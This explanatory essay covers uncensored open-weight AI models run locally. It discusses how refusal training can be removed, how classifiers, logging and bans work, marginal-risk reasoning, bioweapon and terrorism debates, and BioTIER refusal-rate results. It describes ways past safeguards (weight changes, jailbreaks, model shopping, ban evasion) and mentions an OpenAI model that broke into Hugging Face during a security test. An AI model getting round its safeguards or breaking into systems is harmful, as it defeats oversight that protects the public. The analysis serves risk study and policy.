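# Uncensored AI models run on private computers: lost safeguards and evidence of added danger

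## Hosted models, local models and questions that can serve safety or harm

An uncensored AI model is a language model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. It is made from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained files so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change it. People can run uncensored models on their own computers, where no company sees what they ask. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let the public use their best-known models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only through the companies' services. The companies train these models to decline some requests about weapons, poisons, pathogens and hacking, and they can watch for users who keep asking. A person who switches from ChatGPT to an uncensored model at home loses both protections. People disagree about how much danger this adds, partly because they use terms loosely.

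### Weights and who holds them

A language model is mostly a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, which then determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. The NPR reporter Huo Jingnan, in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has that file and a computer strong enough to run it has the whole model, including whatever it learned in training.

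With a hosted model, that file stays with the host. A user types into a website or app, or sends requests from a program through an interface known as an API, and gets text back. According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers new to the debate about AI and biological weapons, this lets the host see what people ask, add safeguards, and keep users from retraining those safeguards away. The last protection is limited because some hosts sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that such services can override a hosted model's guardrails too. Users also jailbreak hosted models, which means using clever wording to get around a safeguard without removing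 it.

The developer of an open-weight model gives away the model file, which is less than "open source" usually promises. Young (2026) explains in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* that the Open Source Initiative's definition of fully open AI also covers the training data, which most developers keep to themselves. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are all open-weight models. Nobody can take back such a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, notes that Hugging Face and GitHub, where people share models and code, can delete their copies. That puts off many casual users, but a determined person can still get a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

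A company can download an open-weight model, run it on its own servers and sell access. Like any other host, it can then choose to keep logs, add filters and close accounts. A local model is an open-weight model that runs on hardware the user controls, with no company in between. It works without an internet connection.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can log or block requests | Who can end access |
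|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The host | The host | The host, for everyone |
| Open-weight model on a third party's servers | Anyone who downloads them, including the server company | The server company | The server company, for its own customers only |
| Local model | The user, and anyone else who downloads them | Only the user | Nobody but the user |

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, changes the model's weights, and someone who has the weights can undo it. *The Open-Weight Problem* stresses that this training governs what the model does with its knowledge but does not remove the knowledge. Classifiers are separate programs that read requests or answers and block dangerous ones. They run on the host's servers, so a download does not include them. A local model is therefore not necessarily uncensored. Someone who runs an unaltered open-weight model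 at home loses the classifiers and the monitoring but still gets refusals, which disappear only if somebody alters the weights.

The person who removes a model's safeguards need not be the person who uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the somewhat reassuring point that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues answer that users' skill matters less than it seems, because a capable team can strip a model once and publish it for people who couldn't do it themselves. They are plainly right about this, since thousands of such models are already public. However, "uncensored" describes only a model's behaviour, and a model that answers every question may still answer many of them wrongly.

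### One question, two askers

A hazard question is one whose answer could help someone either prevent serious harm or cause it. For example, a hospital toxicologist asks how soon the symptoms of a certain poison appear and how doctors tell them from an ordinary illness. She wants to catch a poisoning in time, but a poisoner could use the same answer to avoid detection. A network administrator who needs to secure a server running outdated software asks how an intruder could get into it, and an intruder could ask the same question in order to break in. A family living beside a chemical works asks which accident there would be the worst and how long they would have to get indoors, and someone planning to cause that accident could ask exactly the same question.

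The wording of a question doesn't show which of these people is asking, because they differ in what they will do with the answer and a model receives only text. A stated purpose helps little, since the poisoner can easily claim to be a toxicologist and a real toxicologist in a hurry may not mention her job. Sorting questions by subject also fails, because the same facts can often be used to protect people or to harm them. Dangerous information also need not be secret. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, uses "dual-use information" to mean information that could support the making of a weapon but is not sensitive.

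OpenAI changed its training partly for this reason. Its older method trained models to comply or refuse based on the apparent intent behind a request. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a newer method that judges the answer instead. It penalises unsafe output in proportion to the severity of the potential harm and rewards whatever help remains possible. OpenAI found that GPT-5, which had the new training, was safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful than its earlier model o3. Under this method, the toxicologist and the poisoner both get a general explanation without usable instructions. That is a sensible compromise when the two cannot be distinguished, but a toxicologist who needs the detail does not get it.

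Models apply even this compromise inconsistently. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests them with matched sets of prompts that keep the task the same but change the wording to suggest a benign, ambiguous or malicious purpose. The desired responses are full help, limited help and refusal, respectively. It found that some models reversed their behaviour after a slight rephrasing, and some looked safe on average but treated versions of the same task inconsistently. The test is also easier than real use in one respect, because its malicious prompts show signs of malice, while a careful poisoner would send the benign version.

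### What companies mean by preparedness

Most hazard questions concern harm to one person or a few, but AI companies reserve their heaviest testing for much larger harms. The term "preparedness" comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out what the company measures before it releases a model. The April 2025 version tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. The first two are the ones that matter for uncensored models. The framework uses "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Poisoning one person falls far below that threshold, although OpenAI says its other safeguards cover lesser harms.

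A danger must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy to qualify for tracking. Nuclear weapons are on a secondary list. The knowledge needed to build a working weapon is classified and the materials are very hard to get, so a company without classified access can learn little about that risk.

The framework has two thresholds. For biology and chemistry, a model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat, and "Critical" if it could, among other things, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The definitions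 may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the framework was on the way. A companion document from May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, already uses a lower threshold to satisfy Californian and European law, counting risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

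OpenAI runs these evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the framework calls for fine-tuning as part of the test if the company plans to publish the weights. The evaluations therefore measure roughly what an uncensored copy could do.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the gain in what a person can do with a model over what the same person can do without it. The usual comparison is with the internet alone, so that

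uplift = (chance of success with the model and the internet) − (chance of success with the internet alone).

Marginal risk belongs to a release. It is the risk that publishing a model adds beyond what existing sources, including models already released, make possible:

marginal risk = (expected harm if the developer releases the model) − (expected harm if it does not).

NTIA defined the term similarly in a 2024 report on open weights, using closed models and other technologies for comparison.

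A model's uplift can be much larger than its marginal risk. In an invented example, 10 of 100 beginners complete a difficult laboratory task with the internet alone, and 40 of 100 complete it with the internet and a new open-weight model, Birch. Birch's uplift is therefore 30 percentage points. But an older open-weight model, Alder, has been free to download for a year, and 38 of 100 beginners succeed with it. Birch raises the success rate only from 38% to 40% compared with the help already available, so its marginal risk is close to zero.

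This result depends on Alder being available. If Alder were a hosted model that reliably refused the task, a wrongdoer without Birch would have only the internet, and the full 30 points would count against Birch's release. Besides uplift, risk depends on how many people would try and how much damage a success would do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating added risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

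The trouble with marginal risk is that the baseline moves with each release. Suppose developers had gone from 10 successes to 40 in fifteen releases of two points each. Every release would have looked harmless compared with the one before, yet the number of capable beginners would have quadrupled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic and adds that developers use different baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects judging each open-weight release against the last as "a slippery slope". The objection is sound, but the two-point figure is still correct, since withholding Birch would prevent very little once Alder is out. That figure is relevant to whether to publish Birch, while measuring how much has changed since people had only the internet requires the 30-point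 figure.

OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. Its High threshold for biology and chemistry compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and that baseline stays fixed as new models come out. But OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

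Good measurements of marginal risk are scarce. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early framework for assessing it and found that existing research was insufficient to determine the marginal risk of open models. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

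### Why people run models locally

Privacy is the most widely cited reason for running models locally. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run their own models, quotes a member who would not send data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data". Another member used a model in therapy work and needed patients' words to stay on the premises. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), social scientists built an AI interviewer that can run on local models because participants speak in confidence and European data protection law makes it awkward to pass their interviews to a commercial provider. The researchers also wanted a model that stays the same, because a host can change or retire its model in the middle of a study.

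Cost is a weaker argument for local models than enthusiasts suggest. A local model has no charge per use, while *HARISSA* (2026) puts the price of a leading hosted model at $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). But the hardware is expensive, as *Beyond Release* (2025) points out, and one forum member estimated that an Apple machine would have to run for six years to pay for itself. A laptop or phone can run only small models, which do worse on complex questions. Some people accept this because they work where the internet connection is poor or absent.

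Researchers have their own reasons to run models locally. Some work on how models function internally requires having the weights, and people who test safeguards can attack an open-weight model with the same tools a real attacker would use.

Some people also turn to local models because refusals irritate them. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained of "paternalistic" filters, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Hosted models do refuse harmless requests, including some from working scientists. WYSU's report also mentions professional uses for models that never refuse, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. These uses and the irritation are reasons to want an uncensored model in particular, whereas a therapist protecting patients' notes or a traveller without a connection can usually use a local model that still refuses some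 requests.

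## Three views of the danger

Uses such as security research justify uncensored models only if the danger is acceptably small, and people who have studied the danger disagree about its size. Some hold that uncensored local models remove a safeguard society needs. Others reply that these models add little to what a wrongdoer already has, or that open models are worth the danger they bring. Several developers of open-weight models avoid a general answer and would test each model before deciding whether to release it.

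The positions overlap. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Adam Hadley, director of the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, calls an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards "close to an ideal terrorist technology", but he also counts open models "among the most valuable developments in the field".

### The case for keeping a barrier

In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), her introduction to a set of policy proposals on biological risk, Sophie Kim argues that refusal training and classifiers can stop most unsophisticated users of hosted models before they get guidance they could act on. She accepts that jailbreaks still work. But every question to a hosted model passes through the company's systems, so a user who gets one dangerous answer by clever wording still leaves a record, and may need many more answers.

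The other premises concern models that no company controls. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by months, so a downloadable model can soon do most of what a hosted model does today. Removing the refusals is not difficult and need not be expensive, according to Hadley. People have done it to large models within days of release, and the modified copies are available on the same public sites as the originals. Kim adds that a user can train a copy further on specialist texts, which could make it far more capable in the areas people would most want to restrict. No one can recall such a copy, whereas a company can withdraw a hosted model that a government considers a security threat. Hadley cites Anthropic's Fable 5 as a case where this was possible.

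If all of this is true, a wrongdoer can pick the most willing model among those able to do the job, and the refusals of the other models protect nobody. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, reached this conclusion in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which compares how models handle biological questions. It found the strongest safeguards in a handful of hosted models, but warned that even these give "little practical security" when highly capable open-weight models answer freely. A host's safeguards therefore still protect people where a task is beyond every open-weight model, but they lose this value as open-weight models catch up.

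Kim's main fear is a biological attack. She writes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and motive when it tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993, but lacked expertise and used the wrong strain of the bacterium. She thinks AI is quickly removing that obstacle, although she grants that models' high scores on virology tests do not yet translate cleanly into an ability to guide a whole weapons project.

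In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the usual objection that such work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and written instructions convey poorly. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. They use these cases to identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put it into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory task that resembles the production of dangerous viruses, and report that all three gave accurate guidance.

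Two of those three, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were hosted models. The result supports Brent and McKelvey's point about skill but weakens the premise that hosted safeguards stop much, at least as of 2024. It also concerns only the quality of the advice. Trials with people are needed to learn whether a beginner could carry it out.

Hadley worries most about individuals who radicalise themselves. He argues that, over a long conversation, a model may correct a misunderstanding or talk someone out of a hesitation, and that many such nudges add up. In his view, people who say that the information was online anyway are imagining a single paragraph that turns someone who cannot build a device into someone who can. His argument is plausible, and it would apply even to a model with no secret information. To counter the claim that a search engine does as well, he cites his organisation's pilot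 test of 27 models. But the testers asked each question only once, so the test can't show what a long conversation does.

People who hold this view seldom want to restrict every model or subject. SecureBio would secure only a "narrow slice" of biological information, and found that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions. Most of Kim's proposals apply only if the US government concludes that the risk is unacceptable. Ryan Greenblatt's essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* concerns models above a certain level of capability. He expects their open release to cause many deaths with current biological defences. He writes that much better screening of synthetic DNA orders would reduce the risk, and that some far higher level of defence would eliminate it.

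### The case that the danger is small, or worth bearing

Sceptics argue that uncensored models give wrongdoers little they don't already have. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that removes refusals, told NPR in a report carried by WYSU that AI is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. NTIA gave the argument some official support in 2024, when it wrote that no model then available helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what the internet offered. It also warned that better reasoning could change this. Models now reason far better, so that finding is no longer good evidence that they add nothing.

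Kapoor and colleagues made a more careful version of the argument in 2024. Their framework for assessing marginal risk starts with the harm people can do without open models and the defences that already exist. The next steps are to assess what an open model adds and how easily others could defend against it. By this reasoning, a model that writes fraudulent emails adds little risk where mail filters catch such emails regardless of who wrote them. They thought the added risk was low for some kinds of misuse, but found too little research to judge the risk overall.

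Practical skill is a further obstacle. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) expect that making a new chemical, biological or radiological weapon will still take a great deal of skill and knowledge. They write that al-Qaeda invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to show a serious operational capability. Kim attributes Aum Shinrikyo's failure to a lack of expertise, which she expects models to supply. Glazzard and colleagues stress the difficulty of making and using the weapons, where written advice may help less. Neither al-Qaeda nor Aum Shinrikyo had a language model to consult, so these cases can't show who is right.

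Most terrorists never attempt anything of the kind. Glazzard and colleagues argue that they look for new uses for ordinary things. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found that a cheap mechanical timer, sold to remind motorists when their parking would run out, worked reliably in bombs. More recently, while political leaders warned of weapons of mass destruction and devastating cyberattacks, terrorists used knives and vehicles. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Terrorists do adopt new means of communication early, and Glazzard and colleagues accept that AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but they see little evidence that it greatly improves what terrorists can do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly predicts that the effect will be "cumulative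 rather than revolutionary", but it quotes their article, so its support is only partly independent.

Hadley agrees with nearly all of their reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. If terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple, easy to get and easy to adapt, he argues, then an uncensored model on private hardware should suit them very well. It is also hard to detect, since there is no account or log, and no company can cut the user off. This exposes a gap in the sceptical article by Glazzard and colleagues, which suggests that terrorists may have made little use of AI partly because they fear surveillance. A local model removes much of that fear.

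A tool can be easy to get and still not help much with an attack. Glazzard and colleagues sort the qualities that attract terrorists to a tool into capability, availability and effect, where effect includes whether the tool is destructive. Hadley's list covers only capability and availability. He needs his separate claims about nudges and about answers that go beyond a web search to show that an uncensored model makes attacks worse or more frequent.

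He also describes the ideal tool as a "frontier" model on private hardware, but admits that an individual could not run the largest new open-weight model at home. He expects that somebody could offer a version without safeguards as a service from a permissive country. That could well happen, but the service's users would again depend on a host who could log their questions.

Defenders benefit from open models too. In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a security test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. CEPA's *Cybersecurity*, a commentary from a policy institute, reports that Hugging Face first sought help from a leading hosted model, but the model's safeguards hindered the work. The company then used an open Chinese model, which worked. Refusals can therefore hurt defenders when they urgently need help. Still, the episode is a better argument for open-weight models that answer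 security questions than for models that refuse nothing. Vetted access, in which a host relaxes its limits for users it has checked, might have worked equally well.

The capability lag may also help defenders. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best hosted models to find and patch flaws may keep an advantage over attackers who have only open-weight models. But *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a release policy statement from Thinking Machines, which publishes its own models, notes that attackers could use such capabilities against large numbers of unpatched systems. Organisations that don't use the lag to patch their systems would not benefit from it.

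Weidmann's argument about power could hold even if the danger is large. He objects that a "very small set of entities", the big AI companies, decides what a model may say, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". If powerful people have unrestricted models and nobody else does, he says, the difference "will lock in power structures forever". His premise is already partly true, since OpenAI has test versions that almost never refuse. His prediction is much more speculative because it assumes that the refused answers are a significant source of power, which is easier to believe of hacking than of most other subjects that models refuse.

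Others make a milder form of the argument. Kapoor and colleagues list wider distribution of decision-making power as a benefit of open models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) also say that open models decentralise power, though their paper, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, is about the risks. This supports publishing weights but not removing every refusal, because people can adapt a model to their own values and needs without making it answer questions about nerve agents. Weidmann's broader objection still applies, because somebody has to choose which refusals stay.

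Glazzard and colleagues add that fear can itself do harm. Governments that devote money and attention to AI-enabled terrorism have less for other protection, and alarm can lead them into bad decisions. Glazzard and colleagues cite the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, which helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Hadley makes almost the same complaint about money spent on the risk that AI escapes human control, and would rather spend it on harms such as terrorism and fraud.

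### The case for testing each release

A developer with a finished model can ask the narrower question of what danger publishing that model would add. OpenAI asked this before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025. According to the *gpt-oss model card*, the company concluded that an attacker could not train the larger model to reach OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry or for cyberattack. It also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

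The High threshold limits how dangerous the model itself can be, whatever else people can download, while the question about advancing open models concerns marginal risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the method, describes how researchers made copies of the model that no longer refused, trained them to perform as well as possible on dangerous tasks, and compared them with leading open-weight models and OpenAI's hosted model o3.

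The comparison with o3 counts all the help that o3, a hosted model, could give without its safeguards as already available. That is true only if people can easily get around those safeguards, so the comparison assumes that they stop little, when how much they stop is itself in question. The comparison with open-weight models avoids this problem.

Thinking Machines gives the fullest account of the reasoning. Before publishing its models Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company tested them itself, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. But it calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", because a model with no new dangerous capabilities may still make existing ones easier to use. So it also considered whether Inkling's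 handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would have that effect.

Reflection AI, an American developer, has made a more general commitment. Its job advertisement for a safety lead, *Member of Technical Staff*, says the person hired will confirm that every release meets the company's "risk thresholds". These could be fixed limits, comparisons with other models or both. Reflection released its first open model, Beam, in October 2026. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Beam trails the best Chinese open models on a common test of agents working at a command line. This result is consistent with low marginal risk but does not establish it, because the test does not measure help with weapons.

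Outside the companies, advocates of testing want stricter requirements for more capable models. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive evaluation, with outside audits and monitoring after release, for open-weight models that are more capable than the best hosted ones. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers that let developers release models more openly as they demonstrate safety. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society could make open-weight models safer. Thinking Machines would widen access in stages, only as far as the evidence supports, perhaps starting with a monitored service for a few users. Under this approach, a developer might withhold a model until defences improve.

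Tse and colleagues also point out that a test on release day does not settle how much harm may follow, because other people can train a published model further and weaken its protections. They want developers to test again after any important change, such as giving a model new tools. But many developers do little of the testing that open weights call for. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, looked at 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one satisfied all four evaluation practices they checked for, and most satisfied none. Most weights today are therefore not released on the basis of such tests.

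### The baseline that rises with every release

Even a well-run test of marginal risk can allow a large increase in danger through many small steps, which is known as the "boiling frog" problem. If a developer may publish any model that adds less than a set amount to the existing danger, the rule does not limit the total increase, because each release raises the baseline for the next. For example, a limit of five percentage points would block a single increase of thirty points but allow fifteen releases that each add two.

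Imprecise measurement makes the problem worse. A trial with a few dozen participants cannot reliably distinguish a success rate of 38% from one of 40%. If a developer treats "no detectable difference" as a pass, small increases will go unrecorded.

Two companies about to publish equally capable models can also each argue that their own release adds no danger because the other's is coming anyway. But the first release adds whatever harm people do with that model before the second appears, which may be very little if the gap is only a few weeks. The argument fails if the second company is going ahead only because the first did.

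The simplest reply is that the test fits the decision a developer faces, since withholding the fifteenth model would deprive its maker and honest users of something useful and prevent almost no harm. A second reply is that small steps give society time to adapt. Thinking Machines relies on this when it proposes to widen access gradually while defenders patch their systems. Fifteen small increases over several years could do less damage than one jump of the same total size, provided that defences improve in between. In cybersecurity they can, because people can patch software. It is harder to see what would improve so quickly in biology, where the missing defences Greenblatt lists are long-standing work for governments and DNA suppliers.

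The best way to correct the marginal test is to pair it with a fixed ceiling, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The ceiling limits the accumulated rise in risk that the marginal test misses, but it binds only the developers who accept it. Once one company publishes a model above the ceiling, the next such model adds little risk, so a company that withholds its own model to stay under the ceiling does little to protect anyone. A ceiling therefore works far better as a common rule than as one company's promise, and it has to be in force before the first dangerous model is released.

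### The questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and evidence could narrow it.

- What do hosted safeguards stop? The case for a barrier needs them to stop a good deal, at least among people with little skill. Rescorla (2026), in a paper on AI and security policy, considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. If unskilled users get past the safeguards easily too, moving to a local model costs society little protection.
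- What can local models do? A stripped model matters only if it knows enough to help, and the largest open-weight models do not fit on a home computer. The answer also determines how much a new release adds.
- Does a model's help change what people achieve? Brent and McKelvey think a model can put much of the needed skill into words, while Glazzard and colleagues expect the practical difficulties to remain. A model's test scores cannot decide between them, but trials that compare people working with and without a model can.
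- Is misuse already happening? Sceptics emphasise how few of the predicted uses have appeared. Hadley replies that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. Private use of local models is harder still to observe, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety.
- Can other controls stand in for the lost safeguards? DNA suppliers can screen orders and software makers can patch flaws whichever model an attacker uses. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model during training, so that stripping its refusals reveals less. If such measures work well, people could accept much of the case for a barrier and still favour publishing weights.

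## What a hosting company does, and what is lost without it

A model's own refusal is only one of many safeguards a hosting company can use against dangerous answers. When people move to local models, society loses whatever protection those safeguards provided, which varies greatly from one hosted model to another.

| Safeguard | Unaltered local model | Uncensored local model | Open-weight model on a third party's servers |
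|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Remains | Gone | Remains, unless the company runs an altered copy |
| Classifiers | Gone | Gone | Only if the company adds them |
| Logging and detection | Gone | Gone | The company decides |
| Identity and region checks | Gone | Gone | The company decides |
| Account bans | Gone | Gone | Possible, but the user can go elsewhere |
| Reports to authorities and other companies | Gone | Gone | Possible if the company keeps logs |
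| Later repairs | Only if the user installs a newer version | Only if the user gives up the altered version | Possible |
| Withdrawal of the model | Impossible | Impossible | From that company's servers only |

### How each safeguard works

People can remove a model's refusal training. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by the British government's AI Security Institute, confirms that this takes few resources. Refusals can be fragile even in an unaltered model. Stephen Turner (2026), in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, describes a weekend project by Caleb DeLeeuw on five small models. One of them refused 65 of 75 biology prompts in its normal set-up and none after a minor technical change. This is weak evidence about large models, but most home computers can run only small ones.

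Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers. Staff write rules about which biology questions to let through, prepare training data that follows the rules, and train the classifier on it. When the classifier flags a request or an answer, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological skills that would be less useful to an attacker. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifier to catch some questions that are very probably harmless. When Fable 5 came out, the classifier caught so many of these that the system diverted almost every biology question. A new version in August 2026 cut the diversions by about 85%.

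Anthropic could make this change within weeks because the classifier is separate from the model. For the same reason, a local user can switch off any classifier a developer supplies with the weights. Even a hosted classifier checks only the traffic the company runs through it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months, during which contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models.

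Logs let a host look back over weeks of conversations and compare accounts. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), a safeguards team monitors use and may warn users, limit what they can do or close their accounts. Some business customers have agreements that the host will keep none of their data, so it has little to search. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a compromise in which large customers will store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic says it will still be able to detect misuse, but by default any human reviewer will work for the customer. This should work well if a hospital has one dishonest employee, but less well if the customer itself is misusing the model.

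A person who uses an open-weight model on someone else's servers may not know which company receives their questions and can log them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on its investigations, the Chinese developer Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days without telling the customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi.

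Anthropic does not offer its models in some countries. Its investigators found people getting around this with rented servers in the United States, randomly generated email addresses and resellers who put many customers behind one account. The investigators saw only people who got in, so these cases can't be used to estimate how many the checks turned away. Bans can also be evaded, since a banned user can open another account under a new name, and one operator was back within days. But a banned user still loses time and money, while someone running a model on their own computer never faces a ban.

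A host can also tell a government or another AI company what it has found, which is especially useful when someone splits a project across several companies' models. Anthropic did this in some of its biology investigations. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company acted voluntarily, with no legal guardrails behind it. Another host could see the same activity and do nothing.

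When someone finds a new jailbreak, a host can block it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version and hope people switch to it. People who want to use the jailbreak will keep the old version.

As a last resort, a host can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Graham Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the company was preparing to restore global access after the United States lifted export controls.

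### One question about a poison

Suppose the hospital toxicologist asks Claude Fable about a poison's symptoms. A classifier checks the question first, and the result is hard to predict. Anthropic wants the model to help healthcare professionals with clinical tasks, but it also lists toxicology among the dual-use subjects it diverts, and her question is both clinical and toxicological. If the classifier flags it, Opus 5 answers instead. She may get a good reply, or a general one that leaves out the detail she needed.

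A poisoner who types the same words gets the same treatment, so at this point the safeguards have done little except perhaps make the answer vaguer. But if the poisoner then asks where to buy the substance and whether a post-mortem would find it, the host can reinterpret the first question, close the account and call the police. It will miss some such people, and it may wrongly suspect a toxicologist preparing a lecture on murder cases.

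An unaltered local model might answer the question or refuse it. If it refuses, either person can try another model or an uncensored copy. The uncensored copy will also answer the poisoner's later questions, though perhaps wrongly, and no outsider will see all the questions together. The toxicologist also gains some privacy, but the poisoner needs it far more.

### How often models refuse

The BioTIER benchmark, which SecureBio published in July 2026, measures the first of these obstacles, whether a model or its filters block a plain request. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models from ten developers with 542 prompts. Specialists with doctorates wrote all of the prompts, which fall into three tiers:

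- 249 concern the most dangerous subjects, such as how to obtain high-risk pathogens. Models should refuse these to practically everyone.
- 149 concern research that has legitimate uses but could also be misused. Models should answer these only for verified scientists.
- 144 are harmless, though many touch on alarming subjects such as bioweapons. Models should always answer these.

The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each model. Unless a filter had already blocked the request, they used three other models to judge whether the reply contained the requested content. If it did, they counted it as an answer, even if it included warnings.

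Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts in the two restricted tiers, while DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, refused 5.6%. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%. But hosting a model does not make it strict. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller hosted model, refused 41.1%, less than gpt-oss-120b, and Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12%. Newer models from Google and OpenAI are much stricter than their older ones, and Anthropic concentrates its strongest protections on its most capable models.

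These results suggest that removing a model's refusals may matter less than people who worry about uncensored models think. The unmodified DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, so removing its refusals would add very few answers. The change would matter much more for gpt-oss-120b, which refuses nearly half of them. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to DeepSeek-V3.1 removes most of the protection against direct questions, even if no one alters the weights.

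A wrongdoer who is refused by one model can also try another. Marshall and colleagues examined this "model shopping" and found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 restricted prompts, and that adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Four leading hosted models together answered about 60% of the restricted prompts, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, contributed nothing to that total. Even the strictest models shared a weakness in one theme, which SecureBio keeps secret. That theme accounted for over 40% of the restricted prompts that the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it.

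Hosts also change their safeguards without changing the model's name. The researchers tested four hosted models again on 2 July, only weeks after the first run:

| Model | Restricted prompts refused, first run | Restricted prompts refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

Gemini's improvement came with a new filter outside the model, and Gemini still answered almost all the harmless prompts. Nobody can make this kind of repair to a downloaded copy. But GPT-5.5 and Grok became more permissive within the same few weeks, so being able to change safeguards later is an advantage only if the host does it well.

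BioTIER has important limits, which the researchers acknowledge. Each test is one English prompt without a jailbreak or a follow-up question. The judges did not check whether answers were correct, so DeepSeek-V3.1 may have answered some of those 379 prompts badly. BioTIER also cannot measure logs, bans or investigations, because it covers only single replies.

### Getting past a refusal on purpose

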